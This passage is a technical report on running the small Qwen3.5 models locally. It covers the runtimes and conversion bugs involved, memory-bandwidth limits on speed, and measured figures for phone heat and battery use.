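| Laptop with 8 GB, few programs open | 4B (calculated) | – | 9B (calculated) |
| Graphics card with 8 GB | 4B (calculated) | 9B (calculated) | – |
| Laptop with 16 GB | 9B (calculated) | – | – |

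## The software that runs the models, and why porting them was hard

A model that fits in memory still needs a runtime that can run all its operations on the device's chips. llama.cpp and Apple's MLX could do this for Qwen3.5, including image input, when the small models came out. Google's LiteRT-LM took months longer because the models' Gated DeltaNet layers use operations that its graphics software either didn't support or computed wrongly. Neural processors can also run some of the models, but mostly in text-only versions that few people have tried.

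### From Alibaba's files to an answer

Alibaba publishes each model's weights in the safetensors format, with the settings, vocabulary and chat format in separate files. According to Qwen's model card for the 2B, these files work with server software such as vLLM and SGLang. Someone has to convert them before the model can run on a phone.

How hard a model is to port depends on the runtime. The developers of llama.cpp and MLX write code by hand for each new family of models, and their converters mostly rename and rearrange weights to suit that code. The converters for LiteRT-LM, ExecuTorch and Core ML instead run the model's original Python code once, record every operation, and store the resulting list, called a graph, in the file with the weights. These runtimes need little code for each family, but the software for the phone's chip has to support every operation in the graph.

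The person converting the model usually also quantizes the weights, then packages the result. According to ziyunli's study notes on running Qwen3.5, a GGUF file contains the weights, settings and vocabulary. A user who only wants text therefore downloads a single file. When the app opens that file, the runtime loads the weights and prepares the calculations for the device's chip.

Next, the app applies the chat template, a short script that turns the conversation into one continuous text with markers showing who wrote each message and where it ends. The template also controls thinking mode. To turn thinking off, it starts the reply with an empty reasoning block, so the model goes straight to the answer. Apps and publishers choose different defaults, so the same model can seem slower in one app than in another. Thinking is on in LM Studio's catalogue page for the 4B, but off for all four small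 models according to Unsloth's llama.cpp instructions.

The runtime checks each new token for a marker that ends the reply. Qwen3.5 has one marker for the end of a chat message and another for the end of a text, but its configuration file lists only the second. An early LiteRT-LM version of Qwen3.5 0.8B copied that setting, so the message marker appeared as text in its replies until the developers added that marker to the list on 7 August 2026.

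### llama.cpp, and Ollama's trouble with images

llama.cpp runs on more kinds of hardware than the other runtimes. The build list in *mtmd*, a release from August 2026, covers Macs, iPhones, Android, Linux and Windows, with versions for Nvidia cards, Intel chips and Qualcomm's Adreno graphics chips. PocketPal uses llama.cpp on phones, and LM Studio and Ollama use it on PCs.

It supported Qwen3.5 before Alibaba released any of the models. JJJYmmm (2026), in *[MODEL] support qwen3.5 series* submitted the code on 9 February after testing it on preview weights from the Qwen team, with and without images. The project accepted it the next day. JJJYmmm could build on existing code for Qwen3-Next, an earlier Alibaba model with the same kind of layers.

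A reviewer noticed that the code copied data unnecessarily. In the 4B, each Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 value heads but only 16 key heads, so two value heads share each key. Alibaba's weights put value heads that share a key next to each other, so the matching keys run 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on. llama.cpp's multiplication instead repeats the keys as a block, from 1 to 16 and then from 1 to 16 again, so the code had to make rearranged copies of the keys and queries. JJJYmmm changed the converter to reorder the value weights once, when it creates the file. Making this change a few weeks later would have made every GGUF file published by then incompatible.

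In March, llama.cpp's *llama : enable chunked fused GDN path* added a single kernel (a program that runs on a graphics chip) that carries out the whole Gated DeltaNet update on Apple's graphics chips. With it, the chip doesn't have to start a separate kernel for each multiplication and addition.

To process images, llama.cpp needs a second GGUF file, the "mmproj" file, which contains the image encoder. According to the llama.cpp documentation, the developers keep the code that prepares images outside the core library because models do this in such different ways. This split caused the best-known problem with Qwen3.5 on PCs.

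Ollama is a program that downloads and starts a model with one command. PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.17.5 Adds Qwen 3.5 Models* (2026) reported on 5 March that the program had added the four small models. The release fixed a crash that happened when Ollama split a Qwen3.5 model between the graphics chip and the main processor. It also addressed repetitive replies, which occurred because Ollama's packages had no presence penalty, a setting that makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Some users had to download their model again to get the fix. Ollama's page for Qwen3.5 0.8B now lists a presence penalty of 1.5.

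GGUF files from other publishers were less reliable. In *Unable to use with ollama*, a user got the error "unable to load model" with Unsloth's 8-bit file of the 9B. Another user published Unsloth's 4-bit 9B on Ollama by leaving out the vision file, and recommends llama.cpp to anyone who wants images. Unsloth's guide is therefore too broad in stating that the separate vision files prevent every Qwen3.5 GGUF from working in Ollama. PenguinPulse also listed a fix for imported Qwen3.5 GGUF files in the March release.

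Ollama's library page tags its own Qwen3.5 packages for vision, tools and thinking, although Ziyunli describes them as text-only. The library page is the better source, and it fits the company's earlier work. Ollama had built its own engine for models that accept images, partly because llama.cpp runs the image encoder and the language model separately. By August 2026, Ollama included both an MLX and a llama.cpp engine, according to FreeBSD's *misc/ollama*. For using images in Ollama, its own packages are a better choice than an imported GGUF file.

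### MLX on Apple devices

MLX runs models on the graphics chips of Macs, iPhones and iPads. Locally AI, the app in Grondin's demonstration, is built on it. AI Engineer's *Running Gemma 4 On-Device* reports that LM Studio completed its purchase of Locally AI in April 2026 and that Grondin joined the company. In June the app became LM Studio's mobile app and gained a link to the user's own computers, as LM Studio's *Run (your largest) local models from your iPhone* (2026) announced. A clip of the app therefore no longer proves that the phone itself did the computing.

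Users can sometimes switch runtimes without switching apps. According to its App Store listing, the iPhone app *PocketLM* loads both MLX and GGUF models, including Qwen3.5.

MLX versions can keep the features a chat app needs. *Qwen3.5-2B-4bit*, published by TerminatorPower, is a copy of the 2B for Vanta, another iPhone app. In tests on an Apple computer, it described an image correctly and produced a valid request to use a tool. It is the only model Vanta recommends for iPhones with 4 GB of memory.

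The usual MLX software can't load the image encoder in the mixed-precision OptiQ version of the 2B, because that version lacks a settings file for images and keeps the encoder in a non-standard folder. TerminatorPower avoids this version for that reason. The plain 2B did about as well in mlx-optiq's maths test, so users lose little by choosing it.

### ExecuTorch, MNN and the browser

ExecuTorch is the PyTorch project's runtime for phones and other small devices. A developer used it to convert the 2B and 4B models to run on the main processor, with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit embedding table. According to the page for Qwen3.5 2B, turning on a setting that selects a faster attention kernel doubled the speed on a Mac. That setting is off in ExecuTorch's own configuration for Qwen3.5, with no explanation.

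According to the same page, the file fails to load if the user's program doesn't first import ExecuTorch's kernels for quantized models. This looks like a failed conversion, so someone could easily discard a good file. The pages for the 2B and Qwen3.5 4B report tests only on a Mac. The developer ran the 0.8B on an iPhone 17 Pro, but in an older version without the faster setting.

Alibaba announced support for Qwen3.5 in *MNN*, its own runtime for phones, on 5 March, three days after the small models came out. The company uses MNN in more than 30 of its apps, including the shopping app Taobao, and offers a chat app called MNN Chat for Android and iOS. Ready-made versions of the models, such as taobao-mnn's *Qwen3.5-2B-MNN*, use 4-bit weights.

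Most browser demonstrations use Transformers.js with models in ONNX, another format that stores a graph of operations. *WGPU Qwen3.5 0.8b* runs the 4-bit 0.8B this way and lets the user drop an image into the page. In *qwen35-2b-webgpu*, borkiss wrote the graphics code for the 2B by hand, without ONNX, and got the text model down to about 1.07 GB. Because the size of the first download matters more on a web page than in an app, thomasjvu, in *alkahest-2b-text-q4-onnx*, left the image encoder out of a Qwen3.5-based package.

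### Converting Gated DeltaNet for LiteRT-LM

The clearest record of what went wrong comes from litert-community, a Hugging Face group that converts models for LiteRT-LM. The group began with the 0.8B model and hit its first problems before the model could run.

The original code for the Gated DeltaNet layers creates an identity matrix each time it runs. The converter translated this into an operation that no released version of the runtime supported, so the file would not load. The developers stored the finished matrix in the file instead. They also had to wait for LiteRT-LM 0.15, because earlier versions could not pass the layers' tables and recent inputs from one step to the next. Google's demonstration app, AI Edge Gallery, still contained an older version and could import the model but not start it.

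Then the model gave garbled answers to prompts of certain lengths. When a prompt doesn't fill LiteRT-LM's fixed-size chunks exactly, the runtime fills the unused places with padding. A full-attention layer can simply ignore the padding. A Gated DeltaNet layer updates its tables at every position, so the padding shrank and overwrote what they held about the real text. The fix follows from the update rule. At each padded position, the developers set the decay to 1 and the key and value to zero, which gives

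$$S_t = 1\cdot S_{t-1}(I - 0) + 0 = S_{t-1}$$

The table stays unchanged. They similarly corrected the stored history of recent inputs, which has to end at the last real token.

This version worked, but only on the main processor, because the graphics software rejected the graph. Most of the trouble came from how the original code multiplies tables. To compare 64 keys with each other, each with 128 numbers, it first writes out all 64 × 64 × 128 = 524,288 products and then adds them up in groups of 128. The result has only 4,096 numbers, but the intermediate table has three dimensions, and the heads and chunks add more, bringing the total above four. The rewritten version uses at most four dimensions.

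The developers replaced these steps with ordinary matrix multiplications, which compute the same sums without the large intermediate table. They also merged the dimensions for heads and chunks into one, so sixteen heads and four chunks, for example, become a single list of 64 separate multiplications, a kind of work that graphics chips do very well.

The rewritten graph then exposed a bug in the graphics software. When the model added zeros to the end of a three-dimensional table, the results were wrong unless the zeros went along the last dimension. A missing operation produces an error message, but with this bug the model ran and computed wrong numbers. The developers avoided the bug by joining a ready-made block of zeros to the table instead, which gave the correct result.

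The 4B needed one more change because it has 16 key heads and 32 value heads, the same mismatch that made llama.cpp reorder the weights. Duplicating the keys to match the value heads created a five-dimensional table, which the graphics software rejected. The 0.8B and 2B have equal numbers of key and value heads, so a developer who tested only those two would have missed the problem. According to the page for Qwen3.5 4B, the replacement for the duplication step gives exactly the same numbers as the original.

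The last failure came from Qwen's chat template, not the layers. The template removes the reasoning block from earlier replies, even when the block is empty. LiteRT-LM processes only the new part of a conversation at each turn, so the full text must begin with exactly the text it has already processed. On the second turn, the template removed the empty block from the first reply, so the two texts no longer matched and the conversation broke. The developers switched to a simpler template that keeps the empty blocks.

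Their tests suit these bugs well. For Qwen3.5 2B, they compared the unquantized conversion with the original at 48 positions, and the five most likely tokens were the same at every position. They also checked the first token of the answer for 40 prompt lengths on the CPU and 20 on the GPU, restarting the runtime each time. The range of lengths matters because a few short questions of similar length could have missed the padding error.

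LiteRT-LM had a Qwen3.5 version with image input much earlier. On 10 March, krishnaarora22 produced a 1.1 GB package with separate parts for images and text (*qwen3.5-0.8b local multimodal conversion*). Its page reports only a basic check that the package runs, not whether its answers are right. This is weak evidence that it works, because many of the later bugs didn't stop the model from running.

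### What the phone versions leave out

Many conversions contain only the model's text component. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, has a text-only version of Qwen3.5 that omits the image encoder and the module for multi-token prediction, and litert-community's conversions follow it. This saves work and memory, but the converted files can't read images, even though Alibaba says the models can.

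| Route | Chips used for Qwen3.5 | Image input | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Main processor, graphics chip, Qualcomm's neural processor | Yes, with a second file | Yes |
| Ollama's own packages | Main processor, graphics chip | Yes | Yes |
| MLX | Apple's graphics chip | Yes | Yes |
| Transformers.js in a browser | Graphics chip | Yes, in some versions | Left to the web page |
| LiteRT-LM (litert-community) | Main processor, Apple's graphics chip | No | No |
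| ExecuTorch | Main processor | No | Left to the app |
| Core ML (leok7v) | Apple's Neural Engine, with help from other chips | No | Template included |
| QHexRT | Qualcomm's neural processor, main processor | No | Left to the app |

Tool calling depends mostly on the chat template, which gives the model a list of available tools and the format for calling them, and on an app that can read those calls. Litert-community's simplified template omits the tool instructions. Even complete templates had faults at first. On 5 March Unsloth announced a template correction that improved tool calling, and said it applied to Qwen3.5 files in any format from any uploader.

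Multi-token prediction is meant to speed up generation. An extra module guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses together instead of producing each token in a separate step. Unsloth has a guide to using it with Qwen3.6, the next generation. Going without it may not be much of a loss for the smallest model, which is so small that there is little time to save. A user on Hugging Face reported that the 0.8B ran slower with the module than without it.

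### Neural processors

Most recent phones have a neural processor (NPU), a part of the chip designed for matrix multiplication at low power. Qualcomm's is called Hexagon and Apple's is the Neural Engine. Gated DeltaNet is poorly suited to NPUs because each of its updates depends on the previous one.

During prefill, runtimes often process tokens in chunks so that the chip can work on many at once. But before a Gated DeltaNet layer writes a token's value to its table, it looks up what the table already holds under that token's key, including anything just written for earlier tokens in the same chunk, so each token has to wait for the one before. Suppose three tokens each have the value 8, each key half overlaps the one before, and the first and third keys don't overlap. With full write strength and no decay, the layer writes 8 for the first token. For the second, it finds 4 already there and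 writes the difference, 4. For the third, it finds 2, half of what it wrote for the second, and writes 6.

Written as a matrix problem, with $v$ for the values and $u$ for what the tokens actually write, this is

$$u = v + Au, \qquad u = (I - A)^{-1}v = v + Av + A^2v + \dots$$

The matrix $A$ contains the negated overlaps between keys. In the example, the three terms are (8, 8, 8), (0, −4, −4) and (0, 0, 2), which add up to (8, 4, 6) as before. The series needs only matrix multiplications, and it ends because no token depends on a later one. For a chunk of 64 tokens, however, it has 64 terms, and the numbers in the higher powers of $A$ can become too large for 16-bit arithmetic.

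*When Good Enough Is Optimal*, a paper from Qualcomm, therefore stops the series at $A^3$. It sets the entries for tokens more than three places apart to zero, since the short series gets those wrong, and calls the result $T_0$. It then computes the remaining error, $E = I - (I - A)T_0$, and corrects for it with a second short series in powers of $E$. For a 64-token chunk, 11 matrix multiplications replace 63 sequential steps.

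Stopping early also reduces rounding error when the numbers are quantized. In the researchers' example, adding the fourth power raised the largest value from 978 to 16,216 while most of the others stayed small. A value that large makes the rounding coarser for all the others, as an outlier among the weights does.

On a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, Qualcomm's high-end phone chip, the new method computed the inverse 4.2 times as fast as the usual one for 64-token chunks. It reduced the work of a whole Gated DeltaNet layer in the 4B by 19%, and the unquantized models scored almost the same as before. The researchers timed only one layer, not a complete model. The method should shorten the wait before an answer starts but not speed up the rest of it, because decode handles one token at a time and doesn't need the inverse.

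llama.cpp avoids the inverse on Hexagon by applying the update rule token by token and working on many heads in parallel. Until it had a kernel for this, the main processor had to take over at every Gated DeltaNet layer, which meant 24 interruptions per token in the 4B. wyanzhao (2026), in *hexagon*, measured the effect of such a kernel in May. On the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, the 4B processed a 128-token prompt and generated text about 52% faster than before. On the older Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, the gains were 45% and 24%. A maintainer closed the proposal because llama.cpp already had support for the operation.

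Another Hexagon runtime, QHexRT, has more restrictions. The page for Qwen3.5 0.8B lists only 16-bit and 8-bit versions, because Qualcomm's tools can't yet produce a 4-bit version for this chip. A file made for one generation of Hexagon doesn't load on another. QHexRT also processes the prompt one token at a time, without a fast prefill phase, so long documents take a long time.

The 4B model's layers contain 3.6 GB of 8-bit weights, which exceeded the memory limit for a single program on the neural processor. So the developers split the model into two halves of 16 layers that run one after the other. According to the Qwen3.5 4B page, the split model's answer to a test prompt matched the original model's for all 64 tokens.

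Apple's Neural Engine needs a similar division. In *Model Card for Qwen3.5-0.8B (Core ML, Apple Neural Engine)*, leok7v split the 0.8B into seven programs, with breaks at the six full-attention layers. Because the KV cache keeps growing, separate software runs between these programs to compare each token with it. An app therefore needs a companion runtime as well as Core ML to load the model. In Majima's tests, the 2B also ran through Core ML on an iPhone 17 Pro, again with software written specially for it.

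MNN's compatibility table, which isn't specific to Qwen3.5, shows the same gap. Alibaba gives one of its top two grades to most combinations of number format and phone processor or graphics chip. For Qualcomm's neural processors, MNN supports only the 16-bit format, and Alibaba's grade for it means that it has bugs or isn't optimised.

By the second half of 2026, a few specialists had shown that neural processors can run these models, but hardly anyone was using the results. Hugging Face counted 43 downloads in a month for the 0.8B on QHexRT, 27 for the 4B and 55 for leok7v's version. Ollama's page for Qwen3.5 shows 172,900 downloads in total. With so few users, bugs on neural processors that appear only at certain prompt lengths or on the second turn of a conversation could easily go unnoticed.

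## Speed, heat and battery use

On an iPhone 17 Pro, the 2B model can generate about 24 tokens per second and the 4B about 9, both with 8-bit weights. Both are faster than most people read, so ordinary answers arrive fast enough. Thinking mode is much slower because the model may generate thousands of reasoning tokens before the answer. Phones also slow down within minutes of steady use. Nobody seems to have published a battery measurement of Qwen3.5 answering questions on a phone, so the evidence on battery life comes mostly from other models.

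### Why the two phases run at different speeds

For each token, the chip has to fetch nearly every weight from memory and then do about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. Notebookcheck lists 32 MB of shared cache (fast storage on the chip) for the iPhone 17 Pro, far too little to keep gigabytes of weights for the next token.

The phone's memory moves 76.8 GB per second, in 9,600 million transfers of 8 bytes each. *Current iPhone Lineup* gives the 76.8 GB figure and rates the graphics chip at 2.49 trillion operations per second. Low End Mac's *Apple A19 Pro Specs* and Notebookcheck both give 75.8 GB per second, which is probably a mistake, because the transfer rate and bus width that Low End Mac lists multiply to 76.8.

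The graphics chip can do about 32 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, which holds one 8-bit weight. During decode, the chip does two operations with each weight and then waits for the next, so it is idle more than 90% of the time. During prefill, it can read a weight once and use it for many tokens. Above roughly 16 tokens at a time, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so computing power limits the speed.

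In tests with Google's LiteRT-LM on the iPhone's graphics chip, the 2B processed a 138-token prompt at 237.7 tokens per second, according to the LiteRT-LM page for Qwen3.5 2B, and the 4B processed it at 87.1, according to the page for Qwen3.5 4B. Each model processed the prompt nearly ten times as fast as it generated its answer. Both prompt speeds work out to between 0.6 and 0.7 trillion operations per second, as you would expect if computing power limited both models.

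### The ceiling on an iPhone 17 Pro

Because the chip has to read the weights again for every new token, memory sets a maximum speed for decode:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

In a short chat, the number of bytes read per token roughly equals the size of the text model's file. The table uses the sizes of LiteRT-LM's 8-bit files and typical sizes for 4-bit files.

| Model | Read per token | Ceiling | Measured, graphics chip | Measured, main processor |
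|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 8 bits | 1.97 GB | 39 tokens/s | 24.3 (62% of ceiling) | 16.2 (42%) |
| 4B, 8 bits | 4.10 GB | 19 tokens/s | 9.3 (50%) | 5.4 (29%) |
| 2B, 4 bits | 1.1 GB | 70 tokens/s | – | – |
| 4B, 4 bits | 2.8 GB | 28 tokens/s | – | – |

The standard iPhone 17 has slower memory, at 68.3 GB per second, so its ceilings are 11% lower.

In a test that illustrates the rule, Hugging Face user nikki ran the older Qwen3-4B on a PC's main processor in three file sizes. The 8.05 GB file gave 2.52 tokens per second, the 4.28 GB file 5.04, and the 3.31 GB file 5.9. Multiplying size by speed gives about 20 GB per second in each case.

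The chip also has to read the KV cache for every token, so long chats are slower. With 32,768 tokens in context, the 4B's cache adds 1.07 GB to the 2.8 GB of 4-bit weights, and the speed ceiling drops from 28 to 20 tokens per second. If all 32 layers used full attention, the ceiling would drop to 11. The Gated DeltaNet layers therefore save time as well as memory, but the saving is small in a short chat.

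### Measured speeds

The next table lists decode speeds. Mirai Labs tested its own 4-bit version of the 2B and names the chips but not the devices. Hob-forge ran the 4B on an Nvidia graphics card. The LiteRT-LM result for the 0.8B comes from the page for Qwen3.5 0.8B. The ExecuTorch result comes from an earlier phone test of the 0.8B, mentioned on a developer's page for Qwen3.5 2B. *Qwen3.5-9B-oQ4e-mtp* is a 4-bit version of the 9B for Macs.

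| Model | Bits | Device | Runtime | Prompt tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 8 | iPhone 17 Pro | LiteRT-LM, main processor | Not given | 33.4 |
| 0.8B | Not given | iPhone 17 Pro | ExecuTorch, early version | Not given | 10.5 |
| 2B | 8 | iPhone 17 Pro | LiteRT-LM, graphics chip | 138 | 24.3 |
| 2B | 8 | iPhone 17 Pro | LiteRT-LM, main processor | 138 | 16.2 |
| 2B | 4 | A18 Pro chip | Mirai | Not given | 44 |
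| 2B | 4 | M1 chip | Mirai | Not given | 41 |
| 2B | 4 | M2 chip | Mirai | Not given | 69 |
| 4B | 8 | iPhone 17 Pro | LiteRT-LM, graphics chip | 138 | 9.3 |
| 4B | 8 | iPhone 17 Pro | LiteRT-LM, main processor | 138 | 5.4 |
| 4B | 4 | Nvidia RTX 5070 | llama.cpp | None | 138 |
| 4B | 8 | Nvidia RTX 5070 | llama.cpp | None | 102 |
| 9B | 4 | M5 MacBook Air | oMLX, with multi-token prediction | 1,024 | 43.5 |

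Each LiteRT-LM figure for the 2B and 4B comes from a single run on a cool, unplugged phone, so it measures the speed of a first answer rather than later ones. The first launch takes much longer. On the graphics chip, the 2B took about 60 seconds to load and the 4B took 66, because the phone had to compile the graphics programs. The 0.8B took 22 seconds on the main processor.

None of the computer results in the table is known to come from a machine with 8 GB of memory. The M1 result should still apply to an 8 GB MacBook Air, since Mirai's model occupies less than 1.23 GB. The RTX 5070 has 12 GB of its own memory, but the 4B fits on an 8 GB card, where its speed would depend on the card's memory bandwidth. *Running a Local LLM on a Consumer GPU 8GB VRAM* (2026) describes running the 9B on a laptop with an 8 GB RTX 3070 Ti, at 5.32 bits per weight. The weights take up about 6 GB and the card's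 memory moves 448 GB per second, so the model could generate at most about 75 tokens per second. A PC without a graphics card is far slower. At the 20 GB per second that nikki's machine achieved, the 4-bit 4B would generate about 7 tokens per second and the 2B about 18.

### Why the same phone gives such different figures

Part of the difference in speed comes from the number of bits used per weight. Mirai's 2B model generated 44 tokens per second on the A18 Pro, while LiteRT-LM reached 24.3 on the iPhone 17 Pro, which has a newer chip. Mirai's file is a little over half the size of LiteRT-LM's.

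Software accounts for most of the remaining speed difference. Both groups also tested the 2B model on Apple's M4 Max, where LiteRT-LM generated 114 tokens per second and Mirai's runtime generated 298. Mirai's smaller file explains a factor of about 1.8, and the runtime explains the other factor of roughly 1.4. LiteRT-LM is probably slower in part because it uses 32-bit intermediate results.

*BaseRT* (2026) compares runtimes more directly, using the 2B model quantized to 4 bits on an M5 Pro. llama.cpp generated 147 tokens per second, Apple's MLX 209 and BaseRT 220. The paper promotes BaseRT, but BaseRT was only 5% faster than MLX, while MLX was 42% faster than llama.cpp.

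On the main processor, something other than memory bandwidth seems to limit LiteRT-LM's speed. The 0.8B model generated 48 tokens per second on the M4 Max and 33.4 on the iPhone, although the Mac's memory is several times faster. If bandwidth were the limit, the gap would be much wider. The LiteRT-LM developers write that the Gated DeltaNet calculation still runs on generic operations, so a better implementation could be much faster on the same phone.

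The ExecuTorch figure of 10.5 tokens per second is too old to be a good guide to the phone's speed. It predates the faster attention kernel, which raised the 2B model's speed on a Mac from 8.2 to 16.6 tokens per second. The 16.6 was measured while another job was running, and the same file reached 33.25 with nothing else running. The file also processes the prompt one token at a time, so a 1,000-token prompt would take half a minute on that Mac before the answer began.

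Speeds on Android phones vary just as much. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older Alibaba model, at 4 bits on several phones. On the OnePlus 15, decode ranged from 12.3 tokens per second with MNN on the graphics chip to 55.7 with llama.cpp on the main processor. Qualcomm's software on the neural processor was the fastest at prefill, at 1,464 tokens per second, but decoded at only 23. The neural processor's extra computing power speeds up prefill but does little for decode, which depends on memory speed.

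A speed quoted for an iPhone 17 Pro is not much use without the number of bits, the runtime and the chip used.

### How long the user waits

At three-quarters of a word per token, 9.3 tokens per second is about 420 words per minute, well above the usual reading speed of 200 to 300. A user who reads along will rarely have to wait for the 4B model, except at the start. The table converts the measured speeds into waiting times, assuming the speeds stay constant.

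| Tokens written | 4B at 9.3 tokens/s | 2B at 24.3 tokens/s | 2B at 44 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (a short answer) | 22 s | 8 s | 5 s |
| 2,000 (reasoning before an answer) | 3 min 35 s | 1 min 22 s | 45 s |
| 32,768 | 59 min | 22 min | 12 min |
| 81,920 | 2 h 27 min | 56 min | 31 min |

Qwen recommends allowing up to 32,768 tokens of output for most queries and 81,920 for very hard maths and programming problems. Most answers stop well before these limits. LiteRT-LM's versions can't produce answers that long, since they turn thinking off and hold only 4,096 tokens. In another app, though, a thinking loop could keep a phone generating text until it reaches the limit.

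Two thousand tokens is a realistic amount of reasoning for an everyday question. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 on a desktop graphics card with 15 prompts, ranging from the capital of France to a short Python program. With thinking on, the 4B wrote about 1,970 tokens per prompt, compared with about 470 with thinking off, estimated from the paper's energy figures. By the same estimate, the smallest model, the 0.8B, reasoned at the greatest length, writing about 3,500 tokens with thinking on and 510 with it off.

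Long prompts also delay the start of the reply. A 3,000-word document is about 4,000 tokens. At the measured prefill speeds, the 4B would take 46 seconds to process it on the iPhone's graphics chip and almost three minutes on the main processor. The 2B would take 17 seconds on the graphics chip. Mirai's version, which processes 429 prompt tokens per second on the A18 Pro, would take 9 seconds.

### What heat does to the speed

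*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measured how phones perform when they answer prompts one after another. This study, too, used Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4 bits, not Qwen3.5. An iPhone 16 Pro running MLX generated the same 819-token essay 20 times, with one second between runs.

| Essays | Thermal state reported by iOS | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal | 36.8 on average, 40.5 at best |
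| 3–16 | Warm | 25.0 |
| 17–20 | Hot | 23.7 |

In the measured runs, most of the slowdown came early, after about 45 seconds of generating text. By the end, the phone's speed had fallen 41.5% from its peak.

A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost less, falling from 12.2 tokens per second at best to a steady 10.4. But the researchers had tried to keep it cool by leaving the screen off and feeding the prompt to the chip in small pieces, which stretched prefill to 91 seconds for a 258-token prompt. In earlier runs without these restrictions, Android had forced the graphics chip to its lowest speed. The test covered one phone of each type at a room temperature of about 22°C, so a phone in a thick case or in the sun could do worse.

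If the 4B on an iPhone 17 Pro lost the same share of its speed, it would generate about 5.4 tokens per second, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take around six minutes. The loss could be smaller because the newer phone may cool itself better, or larger because the 4B is a bigger model and needs more computation per token.

Training produces even more heat than chat. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) reports that an iPhone started at 166 training tokens per second and settled at 83 to 89, with most of the slowdown in the first minutes. Once training stopped, the speed recovered within minutes, although iOS took 26 minutes to report a normal temperature again. A short break can therefore probably fix slow answers, and an app that waits for iOS to report a normal temperature would wait much longer than necessary.

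The one heat test of Qwen3.5 on a phone also involves training. For *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4B model on a OnePlus 15. Without an external cooler, the phone reached Android's "severe" thermal status after about 18 minutes. Pausing training whenever the phone got too warm kept the battery at or below 38.3°C, but training then ran at 53% of its speed with a cooler.

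### Testing the battery claim

The same study comes closest to measuring Qwen3.5's battery use. With its screen on, the cooled OnePlus 15 drew 13.3 to 13.8 watts during training and used 0.23 joules (watt-seconds) per training token above its idle use. Neither figure applies to chat, because training requires extra calculations but also processes many tokens together, so it reads the weights far less often per token.

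The only measurements of battery use during chat are for other models. The iPhone 16 Pro's battery fell by 5 points in the roughly 11 minutes it took to generate the 20 essays. At that rate, a full charge would last a little over three and a half hours. The phone's battery holds about 14 watt-hours, or 50,000 joules, so the test used roughly 0.15 joules per token. The estimate is rough because iOS gives the battery level only in whole points in this test and doesn't give apps access to their own power use.

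Tummalapalli and colleagues report an average of 1.59 watts and 0.146 joules per token on the S24 Ultra with the screen off. The energy figure excludes prompt processing, which took longer than writing the essay. Including it raises the total to about 0.37 joules per token.

Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, measured the energy a Galaxy S25 Ultra used to generate whole answers. They ran eight older models at 4 bits with llama.cpp on the main processor, let the phone cool for 200 seconds between runs and subtracted the power it used when idle. Each model summarised a short text in at most 100 tokens. The smallest, Qwen2-0.5B, used about 50 joules per summary, and the largest, Gemma-2-9B, used more than 300. The phone's battery holds about 70,000 joules, so a full charge would cover about 1,400 summaries with Qwen2-0.5B or 230 with Gemma-2-9B if nothing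 else used power.

The choice of chip also affects energy use. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, the OnePlus 15 used 0.10 joules per written token with llama.cpp on the main processor and 0.32 with Qualcomm's software on the neural processor. Processing the prompt took less energy on the neural processor, at 0.006 joules per token compared with 0.015 on the main processor. Apps that generate long answers may therefore drain the battery faster if they run on the neural processor.

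Prompt wording can also affect energy use. *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B used 80 joules on a plain question and 138 joules on a version padded with distracting text. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 40%. Slowing the model down saves less energy. *EnerInfer* (2026) describes software that holds decode to 10 tokens per second, roughly the pace at which the app displays text, and reports savings of 4.2% to 11% of the device's total energy.

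From these results, a rough estimate for the 4B model at 4 bits is 0.3 to 1.5 joules per token. The lower figure is based on the 1.5B model, which used 0.10 to 0.15 joules per token in the lower-energy tests and whose weights take about a third as much space. The upper figure is interpolated between the smallest and largest models on the S25 Ultra. On a phone with a 15 watt-hour battery (54,000 joules), a 200-token answer would use between 0.1% and 0.6% of a charge, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning would use between 1% and 6%.

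Thinking mode has a greater effect than model size. In the desktop test by Zähl and colleagues, which did use Qwen3.5, the graphics card consumed the following energy per prompt:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 319 J | 2,244 J |
| 4B | 879 J | 3,590 J |

A desktop card draws far more power than a phone, so only the ratios are useful here. The 0.8B model with thinking on used two and a half times as much energy as the 4B with thinking off. Someone who picks the smallest model to save battery and then turns thinking on may therefore use more battery than they would running the 4B without it.

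VentureBeat's claim that the 0.8B and 2B can summarise video "without taxing battery life" looks wrong for long videos. At Qwen's recommended setting, an hour of video becomes up to 224,000 tokens. Even if prefill stayed as fast as it was for the 2B with short prompts, the phone would need 9 to 16 minutes just to process the video. At 5 watts, that would use 5% to 9% of a 15 watt-hour battery. The claim is fair for short answers with thinking turned off, since a user could ask dozens of questions a day and notice little difference in battery life.

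### Multi-token prediction

Multi-token prediction can get past the bandwidth limit by using the computing power left idle during decode to check several guessed tokens while reading the weights only once. *Lever* (2026), a paper on guessing tokens ahead on smartphones, describes the usual approach, in which a small second model makes the guesses. Qwen3.5 uses its own module instead. The main model keeps the guesses up to the first one that doesn't match its own prediction.

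*Beneath the Tokens* (2026) analyses when this pays off. If each guess has the same probability $a$ of being right, and the module makes $k$ guesses, one step produces on average

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k$$

tokens, because a guess counts only if all the earlier ones were right. The speedup is this number divided by the cost of the step, compared with an ordinary one. With two guesses that are each right 70% of the time, a step produces 2.19 tokens. If guessing and checking make the step 30% slower, the model writes 1.7 times as fast. If they make it two and a half times as slow, the user would be better off without them.

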